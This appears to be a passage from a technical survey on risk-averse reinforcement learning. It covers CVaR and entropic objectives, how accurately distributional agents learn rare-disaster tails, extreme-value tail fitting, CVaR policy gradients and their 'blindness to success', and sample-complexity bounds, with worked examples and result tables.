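Adding one choice before the earlier fork shows both failures at once. The agent can accept a sure −4 or enter the fork. If it enters, it has a 0.25 chance of getting −10, and otherwise it chooses between a sure 3 and the gamble on 0 or 12. The risk level is again 0.5.

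At the fork, the gamble has a CVaR of 4, so an agent using the greedy rule would gamble. The distribution it learns for entering is therefore −10, 0 and 12 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which has a CVaR of −5. That is worse than −4, so the agent doesn't enter. The table compares its policy with the best policies for the two standard objectives.

| Policy | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
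| Greedy rule: accept −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Best for static CVaR: enter, then take 3 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Best for nested CVaR: enter, then gamble | −5 | −3 |

The greedy rule gives a policy that is worse under both objectives than entering and taking the 3. The learned distributions are all correct, so the only problem is how the agent uses them. It refuses to enter because of a gamble that an optimal policy under the static objective would avoid.

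Lim and Malik also ran a three-step test in which the agent chooses at each step between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Independent rewards partly offset one another, so the safer action is better over the whole run only at risk levels below about 0.6, but it is better for the last step alone at levels below about 0.8. At risk levels between about 0.6 and 0.8, the greedy agent is therefore needlessly cautious on the last step.

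### Combining the distribution with a target

Lim and Malik fix this by adding the running target from the previous section. The agent chooses its first action by CVaR and sets the target $z$ to the $\alpha$-quantile of that action's return. From then on, it updates the target after each reward and chooses the action with the smallest average shortfall below the target, which it computes directly from the learned quantiles.

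Learning the distribution needs much less experience than learning average shortfalls directly, because it gives the shortfall for every target at once. An agent that learns average shortfalls may have to see the same transition many times under different targets. However, the method stores only one distribution for each state and action, although the true distribution can depend on the target through the agent's later choices. The theory therefore covers only problems in which the best policy is unique and doesn't depend on the target. Even for these problems, Lim and Malik show only that the update leaves the right answer unchanged under certain conditions, and they leave open whether learning reaches it.

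In a task of deciding when to exercise stock options, the repaired agent still achieved a higher CVaR than both the greedy and the risk-neutral agents, especially at low risk levels. The test on real prices was small, with only ten 100-day episodes per stock for each policy, but the ranking was the same in 1,000 simulated episodes. In Asterix, with $\alpha = 0.25$, the repaired agent had the highest CVaR overall, and the greedy agent had a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral one.

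*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* gives a more general solution. Its method keeps a separate return distribution for every combination of state and stock, the running quantity that records past rewards. At each step, the agent chooses the action whose distribution, after adding the stock, scores best under the designer's objective. The paper proves that this works over a finite horizon if the objective has a form of the independence property from the previous section and if discounting two returns by the same factor never reverses the preference between them. If either condition is not met, the method fails in some MDP. CVaR lacks independence, but the average shortfall meets both conditions, so the agent minimises the average shortfall instead, as in the target method.

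For runs without a fixed end, the paper adds a third condition, that a small change in the distribution changes the score at most proportionally. Using the probability of a return above 0 as the score violates this condition, and the method can then fail. Suppose that at each step the agent can either wait and receive nothing, or collect a reward of 1 and stop. Collecting later gives a smaller return that is still above 0, so waiting one more step never lowers the score. The agent may therefore wait forever and end up with a return of 0. Whether the third condition is strictly necessary is an open question.

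The paper also presents a neural-network version that adds stock to QR-DQN. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various final scores that the designer specified through the initial stock. The convergence proofs are for exact updates and don't cover this version.

### Actor-critic methods for spectral measures

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, extended the target idea to any spectral measure with bounded weights. For CVaR, a fixed target turns the objective into the average of a function of the return, a line with one bend at the target. A general spectral measure needs a concave function $h$ with many bends, one at each quantile where the weight changes. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

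1. It reads the distribution of returns at the start from the critic and computes the best $h$ for that distribution with a closed formula.
2. It trains the policy to maximise the average of $h$ applied to the total return. The state includes the reward collected so far and the current discount factor.

Moghimi and Ku proved that, in finite problems, the objective never gets worse from one round to the next and its value converges, but that value may not be the best one. For example, in the original fork at $\alpha = 0.55$, the algorithm can start from the policy that gambles. That policy's 55% quantile is 12, so the target is 12. The gamble has a smaller average shortfall from this target than the sure 3 does, 4 against 9, so the algorithm stays with the gamble at a CVaR of −3.45, although taking the sure 3 would give −2.91. Searching over all targets, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, avoids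 this problem but is much harder when $h$ has many bends.

The best-controlled experiment used a simulated trading task and changed only how the agent applied the risk measure. Applying it separately in each state gave more conservative policies with lower average returns than applying it once to the total return. Other comparisons also changed the underlying algorithm, so the table pairs each risk-averse agent with its risk-neutral version on three simulated robots, which face random penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. TD3 and DSAC are actor-critic algorithms. The risk-averse objective is 20% mean return and 80% CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. The scores are CVaRs, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

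| Robot | TD3, risk-neutral | TD3, static measure | DSAC, risk-neutral | DSAC, measure in each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 76.4 | 93.3 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Hopper | 95.3 | 99.1 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| Walker2D | 67.0 | 93.6 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

The static measure clearly helped on two robots and made little difference on Hopper, while the greedy rule had little or no benefit on any of them. Each agent had only five training runs, and results varied widely between runs, especially on Walker2D, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

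The advantage was less consistent when the agents learned only from a fixed dataset. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the static measure raised the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ from 37.3 to 43.7. On Hopper, it lowered the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ from 56.6 to 43.4. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the objective relies most on the lowest quantiles, which the critic estimates from the fewest samples.

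## How accurate learned distributions are in the extreme tail

Scarce data can make a learned distribution wrong in the extreme tail, and so can the format in which the algorithm stores the distribution. Even with unlimited data, the stored distribution can fail to show a rare disaster.

### What the stored distribution can represent

The shortcut's disaster has a probability of 0.001, which is below the lowest of QR-DQN's 200 quantile levels. A perfectly trained agent therefore learns a value of 10 for all 200 quantiles and estimates the shortcut's 5% CVaR as 10 instead of −10.2.

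With its range of −10 to 10, C51 records the disaster as −10 and estimates the shortcut's CVaR as 9.6, so the agent still prefers the shortcut to the safe route. Widening the range to reach −1000 causes a different error. The 51 fixed values are then 20.2 apart, so the algorithm has to split the safe route's return of 8 between 10 and −10.2. It puts about 10% of the probability on −10.2, which is enough to make up the entire worst 5%. The safe route's estimated CVaR is therefore −10.2, which happens to equal the shortcut's.

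| Stored distribution, perfectly trained | Shortcut, 5% CVaR | Safe route, 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −10.2 | 8 |
| 200 quantiles | 10 | 8 |
| 499 quantiles | 10 | 8 |
| 500 quantiles | −30.4 | 8 |
| 1,000 quantiles | −10.2 | 8 |
| C51, range −10 to 10 | 9.6 | 8 |
| C51, range −1000 to 10 | −10.2 | −10.2 |

With 500 quantiles, the lowest level reaches 0.001 and the learned distribution includes the disaster, but each stored value has a probability of 0.002, twice the disaster's true probability. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an agent stores $M$ equally likely values and an event has a probability $p$ below $1/(2M)$, the agent must give the event either zero probability or more than $2p$, however it is trained.

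An implicit quantile network estimates CVaR from randomly sampled quantile levels instead of fixed ones. With 32 levels drawn between 0 and 0.05, even a perfect network misses the disaster in about 52% of its decisions, because no level falls below 0.001, and it then estimates the shortcut's CVaR as 10. If exactly one level falls below 0.001, the estimate is −21.6.

### Scarce samples and bootstrapping

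Real agents also have to learn their quantiles from limited data. Somavaji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, point to the standard formula for the variance of a quantile estimated from $n$ samples,

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n f^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the level and $f$ is the probability density at that quantile. The numerator shrinks in the tail, but $f^2$ usually shrinks faster. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the standard error at the worst 0.1% is about 32 times the standard error at the median.

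Bootstrapping, in which the agent learns from its own estimates for the next state, can remove the risk of a disaster from the learned distribution. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps carries a 0.001 chance of a disaster that ends the run, so a run has a 63% chance of ending in disaster. An agent with 200 quantiles rounds the 0.001 at the last step down to zero. At the step before, it combines a new 0.001 with the stored zero and rounds down again. Its estimate is therefore zero at every step, including the start. The same 200 quantiles would clearly show the risk if the agent trained them on the total returns of complete runs.

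### What theory guarantees

Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that draws $n$ sample transitions for every state and action, builds a model from them and uses it to compute $m$ quantiles of the return under a fixed policy. The largest error in any quantile scales roughly as $\sqrt{m/n}$. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) gives the same dependence on $m$ and the number of samples for an agent that updates its quantiles after each sample, provided its step sizes are well tuned. An event of probability $p$ appears in the learned distribution only if there are at least $1/(2p)$ quantiles, so a disaster ten times rarer requires ten times as many quantiles, and therefore about ten times as many samples for the same guarantee.

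These rates describe how fast the agent approaches the best approximation possible with $m$ quantiles, which may still be far from the true distribution. Cheng and colleagues bound this remaining gap by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the return over a probability interval of length $1/(2m)$. For a smooth distribution, the bound falls to zero as $m$ grows. For the shortcut, the return jumps by 1,010 at a single probability level, so the bound stays large however short the interval is. Their theory excludes isolated disasters because it assumes rewards have a continuous density that is positive throughout their range.

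Cheng and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for the average of any smooth function of the return. In a problem with two states, their nominal 95% intervals covered the answer from $m$ quantiles in 83% to 86% of trials with $n = 10$, and in 93% to 95% with $n = 100$. This coverage is far better than their theory guarantees. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the error of the normal approximation is informative only once $n$ exceeds $m^{13}$, which is about $8 \times 10^{16}$ for 20 quantiles. The intervals don't account for the error from using only $m$ quantiles, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the quantiles represent disastrous returns accurately. The trials also didn't include a tail measure such as CVaR.

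### Learned tails compared with simulation

Haußmann and Kandemir measured tail errors directly in a small problem whose true return distribution they calculated exactly and checked against 200,000 simulated returns. A risky action usually leads to a return of about 60 in the first of two rewards, but with probability 0.002, 0.005 or 0.01 it leads to about −80. A safe action leads to about 50. In some versions, the agent chooses two steps before the outcome is decided, so information about the large loss has to propagate back through two rounds of bootstrapping.

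One study compared its own method with six that store equally likely values. Its method learns the gradient of the log density of returns at several levels of blurring, and can use this gradient to draw as many sample returns as it needs. With a disaster probability of 0.005, two steps of delay and 128 stored values, the study's method typically estimated that probability to within a factor of about 1.2. The other methods were wrong by factors of 120 or more, and the worst estimated the probability as practically zero.

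The new method's advantage depends on how many values its competitors store. When they stored 128, the new method was more accurate in all 60 rare-event comparisons. When they stored 512, which required roughly as much computation as the new method, it was more accurate in 40 of 60. Methods that store values need about $10/p$ values to locate the disaster, or 2,000 when $p = 0.005$. With 2,048 values, the best competitor had an error of 0.30 in the CVaR of the worst 0.1%, compared with 6.9 for the new method. The new method still estimated the disaster's probability more accurately.

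The larger CVaR error comes mainly from function approximation. The network's estimate of the disaster's returns was 13 to 15 times too spread out even when the researchers fitted the network to samples from the true distribution, without bootstrapping. The network also does badly when returns take only a few exact values, as they do for the shortcut. In a grid game where the agent could die with probability 0.02, the network's estimates of that probability were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. Estimates from a set of 128 stored values were typically within 16% of the true probability, because the researchers allocated the values to the possible next states in proportion to each state's probability.

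Haußmann and Kandemir also tested agents on four simulated robots. They froze each trained policy and compared its learned return distributions with 1,000 long simulated runs from each of up to 64 starting points. After removing any error in the mean, they measured the remaining Wasserstein distance in units of the true standard deviation. For the implicit quantile network, this distance ranged from 0.73 on one robot to 10.4 on another. On the robot with the distance of 10.4, the network's average return was only 8% below that of the new method, whose distance was 2.25. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the right distribution. The test also provides little information about the extreme tail, because 1,000 runs from a starting point include on average only one from the worst 0.1%.

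### The peaks-over-threshold method

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the size and probability of events too rare to appear often in the data. Its peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve to moderately bad outcomes and extends it to worse ones. In terms of rewards, one picks a low return $u$ as the threshold and records the shortfall $Y = u - Z$ for every run that ends below it. A theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan from the 1970s shows that, for a wide class of distributions, these shortfalls approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold moves further into the tail:

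$$\mathbb{P}(Y > y \mid Z < u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ stretches the curve, and the shape $\xi$ determines how heavy the tail is. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a worst possible return. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and for positive $\xi$ the probability of a large shortfall falls only as a power of its size.

If a fraction $p_u$ of runs end below the threshold, then for any risk level $\alpha$ smaller than $p_u$,

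$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u - \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{(p_u/\alpha)^\xi - 1}{\xi}\right].$$

The formula requires $\xi < 1$, because otherwise the mean shortfall is infinite and CVaR is minus infinity at every level. If 5% of runs end below −20 and $\sigma = 10$, the CVaR of the worst 0.1% is about −69 for $\xi = 0$, −194 for $\xi = 0.4$ and −1,436 for $\xi = 0.8$. A modest error in $\xi$ can therefore change the CVaR estimate severalfold.

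The Pareto curve may fit badly if the threshold is too close to ordinary returns, but a threshold that is too extreme leaves few runs to fit the curve to.

### From critics to hedging policies

Somavaji and colleagues applied this idea to a distributional critic in 2023. For each state and action, their critic models ordinary returns with learned quantiles and extreme returns with a fitted Pareto tail. They proved that this reduces the variance of the extreme quantiles. However, they fit the tail to values drawn from the learned quantiles, so the tail can't capture a disaster that those quantiles missed.

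Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, applied the method to the total returns of complete runs, which avoids bootstrapping. In one test, they used 2,000 runs per update to optimise the CVaR of the worst 0.2%. An ordinary sample average would use only four of those runs. Their method approached the best policy faster than sample averaging did, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. However, the simulated losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, which favoured their method.

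A more realistic test involved hedging, in which a firm that has sold a stock option trades other assets to offset its possible loss. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths per setting to find the best value of the policy's single parameter. Their method came much closer to this value than sample averaging did, especially when each update used 1,000 paths rather than 10,000. Neither method settled on the best value, because both are biased in finite samples.

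Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Pareto tail to limit a high quantile of an agent's costs, and report fewer violations of the limit during training. Two of their choices are questionable. They fit the tail to costs above the average, although the theorem behind the fit supports only thresholds far into the tail. They also reuse old data by multiplying each cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. This preserves the average cost but distorts the tail, because a cost of 10 enters the fit as a cost of 5 if the action is now half as likely.

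*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended the 2024 method to neural networks. The earlier version had to re-evaluate the objective for each policy parameter, which is impractical for a network with thousands of them. The new version differentiates the CVaR formula directly. At each update, it tries 20 thresholds, from the worst 20% of runs to the worst 1%, and chooses one using a series of goodness-of-fit tests. If no threshold is acceptable, it uses the ordinary sample estimate.

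Pérez Mendoza and Godin's main experiment also involved hedging an option. The stock started at 100, the option let its buyer purchase the stock at 140 after 63 trading days, and rare upward jumps in the price caused the largest losses. They trained two identical networks on the same simulated paths to improve the CVaR of the worst 0.1%, one with the Pareto estimate and the other with the sample estimate. They then tested both on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of cases with the highest option payoffs.

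| Hedging loss | Sample estimate | Pareto estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The Pareto network lost much less in the extreme scenarios and did about as well in ordinary ones. The ranking in extreme scenarios was the same with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths. But Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result doesn't show an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, both methods reached a similar CVaR for the worst 0.1%, which they were trained to improve, but the Pareto method reached it sooner. The evidence is therefore stronger for these scenarios than for tail risk in general. Even the smallest training set contained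 about 50 paths from the worst 0.1%, so the experiment didn't test the method with only a handful.

### When extrapolation fails

Extending the curve assumes that moderate and extreme losses have the same kind of cause, which is not true of the shortcut. Suppose its ordinary trips vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has seen no disaster. A curve that fits the worst 5% of trips well would put the CVaR of the worst 0.1% at about 6.6, when the true value is about −1000. If the data included one disaster, a single curve would fit it and the mild shortfalls so badly that a goodness-of-fit test should reject the curve. The method would then fall back on the sample estimate it was meant to improve.

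Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing such a test doesn't prove that the tail is Pareto. Their fitting method estimates the shape $\xi$ from the mean and variance of the shortfalls, so its estimate is always below 0.5. If the true shape were 0.8 in the earlier example, the estimated CVaR would approach −677 as the amount of data grew, while the true CVaR would be −1,436. The fit can instead overstate tail risk when returns are bounded, because a curve with positive $\xi$ gives some probability to losses larger than any that can occur.

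Extrapolation also fails if the process that produces the returns changes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin used the same market model to train their networks and to generate the extreme test paths. In a real market, large losses may become more frequent, or their tail may become heavier. If the share of runs below −20 doubled in the example with $\xi = 0.4$, the CVaR of the worst 0.1% would fall from −194 to −258. If $\xi$ rose to 0.8 instead, the CVaR would fall to −1,436. A curve fitted before either change would still give −194.

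## How much data risk-averse learning needs

Most agents that optimise CVaR learn directly from sampled runs rather than fitting a curve to the tail. They use only the worst few runs, which slows learning and can stop it altogether.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, extended policy gradient methods to CVaR. Let $f$ be the density of the return under policy parameters $\theta$, and let $q$ be its $\alpha$-quantile. Then

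$$\int_{-\infty}^{q} f(z)\,dz = \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{q} z f(z)\,dz.$$

A change in $\theta$ alters both the density and the quantile. Differentiating the two equations gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^q \nabla f\,dz + f(q)\nabla q = 0, \qquad \nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\int_{-\infty}^q z\nabla f\,dz + q f(q)\nabla q\Big].$$

The left equation shows that $f(q)\nabla q$ equals $-\int \nabla f\,dz$. Substituting this into the right one removes $\nabla q$, which would be hard to estimate, and leaves

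$$\nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^q (z-q)\nabla f\,dz = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-q)\,\omega \mid Z \le q\big],$$

where $\omega$ is again the direction that makes a run's actions more likely. From $N$ runs, the agent estimates the quantile as $\hat q$ and the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,Z_i \le \hat q} (Z_i - \hat q)\,\omega_i.$$

No weight in this sum is positive, so the agent learns only by making the actions of its worst runs less likely. With 1,000 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the other 950 runs only help to estimate $\hat q$.

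In an ordinary policy gradient, the designer can subtract any constant from the returns, but here it must be the quantile. Otherwise, adding 100 to every return would change the gradient, even though it can't change which policy is best. The estimate is biased because $\hat q$ is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Tamar and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum if returns are continuous and the batches grow slowly during training.

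They tested it on the video game Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. The CVaR agent had a lower average score but did better in its worst 5% of runs. It avoided building deep wells, which score well when a piece fills them but make the stack taller. At $\alpha = 0.01$ with 200 runs per batch, only two runs fall in the tail. Importance sampling, which deliberately samples more bad runs and corrects for this with weights, more than doubled the speed of convergence.

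### Blindness to success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed that discarding good runs can stop an agent from learning, not just slow it down, even when many of its runs succeed. They called this problem blindness to success.

Suppose that a fraction $c$ of runs, larger than $\alpha$, all end with the same lowest return. The $\alpha$-quantile is then equal to that return. Runs above it have no influence on the gradient, and runs at it have a weight of $Z - q = 0$, so the whole gradient vanishes. The agent can escape only if a batch happens to contain unusually few bad runs. The probability that this happens within $n$ updates is at most

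$$n\,e^{-2N(c-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $c = 0.25$ and 400 runs per batch, the probability of escape is below one in ten million, even over a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because they give a more accurate estimate of the quantile.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation called the Guarded Maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, with probability 0.2, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This path has a higher mean return but a lower 5% CVaR than a longer path around the zone.

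The agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient never learned the long path. At times during training, up to half of the runs in a batch took it, but those runs were never among the worst 5%, so they did not affect the policy. In most updates, all of the worst runs wandered until they reached the limit and returned exactly −32, which made the gradient zero.

The shortcut from earlier sections shows a related trap, in which the gradient doesn't vanish but points the wrong way. Suppose a policy takes the safe route, worth 8, with probability $p$, and otherwise takes the shortcut, which returns 10 or, once in a thousand trips, −1000. Its 5% CVaR is

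$$\begin{cases}-10.2 - 19.8p & \text{if } p \text{ is below about } 0.049,\\ 8 - 20.16(1-p) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best policy is $p = 1$. But when $p$ is small, every safe trip falls in the worst 5%, because 8 is less than 10, and the gradient lowers $p$ further. An agent that starts at $p = 0.01$ therefore moves to $p = 0$ and keeps taking the shortcut. Training first for the mean return, a common way to give an agent a good start, would put it in this position. In the Guarded Maze, too, such a start only encouraged the short path.

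### Gradual caution and harder conditions

The remedy that Greenberg and colleagues proposed combines two changes:

- **A gradual risk level.** Training starts at a risk level of 1, where every run counts, and lowers it steadily to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of updates. The agent can then learn from its successes before it concentrates on its failures.
- **Harder conditions.** A separate sampler learns which conditions produce the worst returns, such as a high chance of meeting the guard, and makes them more common in training. One run in five still uses the original conditions, in case the agent's weaknesses change.

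Weights correct for the oversampling of hard conditions. Exact weights would cancel its effect on average, but Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, so hard conditions can keep some extra influence. If the sampler could draw runs exactly from the worst $\alpha$ fraction, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most $\alpha$ times its former value, which would make up for the discarded runs.

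In the maze, the agent learned the long path only with both changes. With only the gradual risk level, it learned the short path, as expected of an agent that begins by maximising the mean. With only the sampler, it still did not learn from its successes.

In a simulated driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The leading car chose an action 20 times per run and braked hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of runs contained an emergency stop. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its agent kept a longer distance and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. The agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, even though it was trained to improve CVaR.

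The method requires a designer who can control the training conditions and knows which ones to vary. The sampler can make emergency stops more common only because the designer included them among the leading car's actions.

### Learning from the discarded runs

Later methods try to use every run without controlling the environment. Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces each return $Z$ by $\min(Z, q^*)$, where $q^*$ is the $\alpha$-quantile under the best policy, and then maximises the mean. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, since the average shortfall below $q^*$ is $q^*$ minus the mean capped return. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe how the method spreads the capped return over the run. If $k_t$ is the reward collected up to step $t$, the agent receives

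$$\min(k_t, q^*) - \min(k_{t-1}, q^*).$$

Capping removes the trap in the shortcut example if the cap is right. With a cap of 8, an ordinary shortcut trip is worth no more than a safe one, so the mean capped return is $8 - 1.008(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ everywhere. A cap of 10 is the quantile for an agent that always takes the shortcut. With that cap, the mean is $8.99 - 0.99p$, which falls with $p$, so the agent keeps taking the shortcut. The method therefore depends on a good estimate of $q^*$, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

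Without discounting, these per-step rewards are the same as those Muni and colleagues use in their version of the target method. Their version doesn't require guessing the cap because it covers all targets at once.

Luo and Delage instead write the objective as a weighted sum of CVaR and the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$. The two terms are equal by definition, so the objective is unchanged, but the agent can improve them by different methods. It uses the usual gradient for the first term and a recursion for quantiles for the second. Unlike the gradient, the recursion uses data from every run. On tasks where the cautious behaviour was easy to verify, the agent learned much faster than with the plain CVaR gradient and outperformed the other methods in the comparison.

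Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, split the problem into two estimates. For each state, action and remaining target $y$, the agent learns the probability $g$ that its remaining return will be at most $y$. It also learns $f$, the average remaining return when runs that end above $y$ count as zero. The recursion for $f$ is

$$f_t = \mathbb{E}\big[f_{t+1} + g_{t+1}R_t\big],$$

so each reward counts in proportion to the probability that the run will end in the tail. The agent also varies its starting target at random during training, and so tries both bold and cautious behaviour.

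In a small decision problem, this method reached a 10% CVaR of 2.45, compared with 1.96 for a risk-neutral agent and a best possible value of 2.50. On a grid with obstacles, it reached −55.84, about halfway between the risk-neutral agent's −58.37 and the best possible −53.34. But without pretraining on risk-neutral experience, the agent still settled on a poor policy, even with varied targets. Kim and Min also assume continuous returns, which excludes the identical returns that cause the gradient to vanish.

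### Regret and sample complexity

These experiments show that some algorithms waste less data than others. To find out how much data any algorithm needs, theorists use two measures. Regret applies to an agent that learns while acting. If the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in run $k$, its regret over $K$ runs is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z^\pi) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z^{\pi_k})\Big],$$

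with another risk measure in place of CVaR where appropriate. Sample complexity is the number of samples an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. An upper bound describes what a particular algorithm achieves, and a lower bound applies to every algorithm on the hardest problem in a class. If the two match, no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The bounds below are for problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and omit constants and logarithms.

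### Bounds for CVaR

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) proved in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that regret for static CVaR must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ when returns lie between 0 and 1. The corresponding rate for the mean is $\sqrt{SAK}$.

The proof compares two nearly identical actions. Suppose one returns 0 with probability 0.05 and the other returns 0 with probability 0.04, and both return 1 otherwise. Their 5% CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. Telling a 5% failure rate from a 4% one takes on the order of 0.05/0.01² = 500 trials. An agent that maximises the mean would need about 1/0.2² = 25 trials to detect a difference of 0.2 in mean return, which is fewer by a factor of 20, or $1/\alpha$.

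Wang and colleagues' algorithm estimates the average shortfall for each state, action and remaining target, and subtracts a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions and must learn only the transition probabilities. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Wang and colleagues could remove this factor only for returns with a density bounded away from zero. Any problem with an isolated disaster violates this condition.

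*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed the condition without changing the algorithm. A target of 0 has no shortfall, so it scores 0. The algorithm's chosen target $z$ must score at least as well, so its estimated average shortfall $v$ satisfies $z - v/\alpha \ge 0$. Since $z$ is at most 1, $v$ is at most $\alpha$. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 never exceeds its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is at most $\alpha$ plus an estimation error that becomes negligible. The earlier proof bounded this variance by 1.

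Nested CVaR can require far more data. Suppose the agent faces an important choice only after $H-1$ failures in a row, each with probability $\alpha$. Nested CVaR treats each failure as certain, as it did with the machine's three safeguards, so the value at the start depends entirely on that choice. But the agent reaches it in only a fraction $\alpha^{H-1}$ of runs, which is about one in ten trillion for ten failures at $\alpha = 0.05$. A simulator that can start from any state avoids the problem, because the agent can practise the choice directly. Du and colleagues studied regret for nested CVaR in 2022.

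### Bounds for entropic risk

Fei and colleagues proved regret bounds for entropic risk in 2020 and 2021. Over $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the data needed can grow exponentially in $\beta H$, and a simple example shows why no algorithm can avoid this. One policy always returns $H$. Another returns 0 with probability $e^{-\beta H}$ and $H$ otherwise. This rare failure roughly doubles the expected value of $e^{-\beta R}$, where $R$ is the return, from $e^{-\beta H}$ to $2e^{-\beta H}$, which lowers the entropic value by about $(\log 2)/\beta$. An algorithm has to see the failure to tell the two policies apart, and that takes about $e^{\beta H}$ episodes on average.

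With $\beta = 0.1$ and $H = 100$, the two policies differ by 6.9 in entropic value but by less than 0.005 in mean return. The agent has to try the second policy about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times on average to see the failure once. Doubling $\beta$ raises this number to 485 million.

With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $H$. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* gave the first sample-complexity bounds for the recursive objective, assuming a simulator that can sample from any state and action. The lower bound contains the factor $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$, but the upper bound contained its square. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed the square by analysing the same algorithm more carefully. It samples every state and action equally often, estimates the transition probabilities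 and solves the resulting MDP. For learning the values, it needs about

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$$

samples. The lower bound is smaller by the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 1/10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so there is still a considerable gap.

A risk-neutral agent needs about $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ samples. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the entropic lower bound is about twice that number when $\beta = 0.1$ and about 12,000 times that number when $\beta = 0.2$. A small increase in risk aversion can therefore make learning impractical.

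*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* proved in November 2026 that the number of samples needed to learn from a fixed dataset has the same exponential factor. That number also depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy uses. If the dataset rarely includes a cautious action that the best policy needs, the agent needs correspondingly more data.

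### Optimised certainty equivalents and a comparison

CVaR and entropic risk both belong to a larger class, the optimised certainty equivalents. Each has the form

$$\max_z\big\{z + \mathbb{E}[u(Z - z)]\big\}$$

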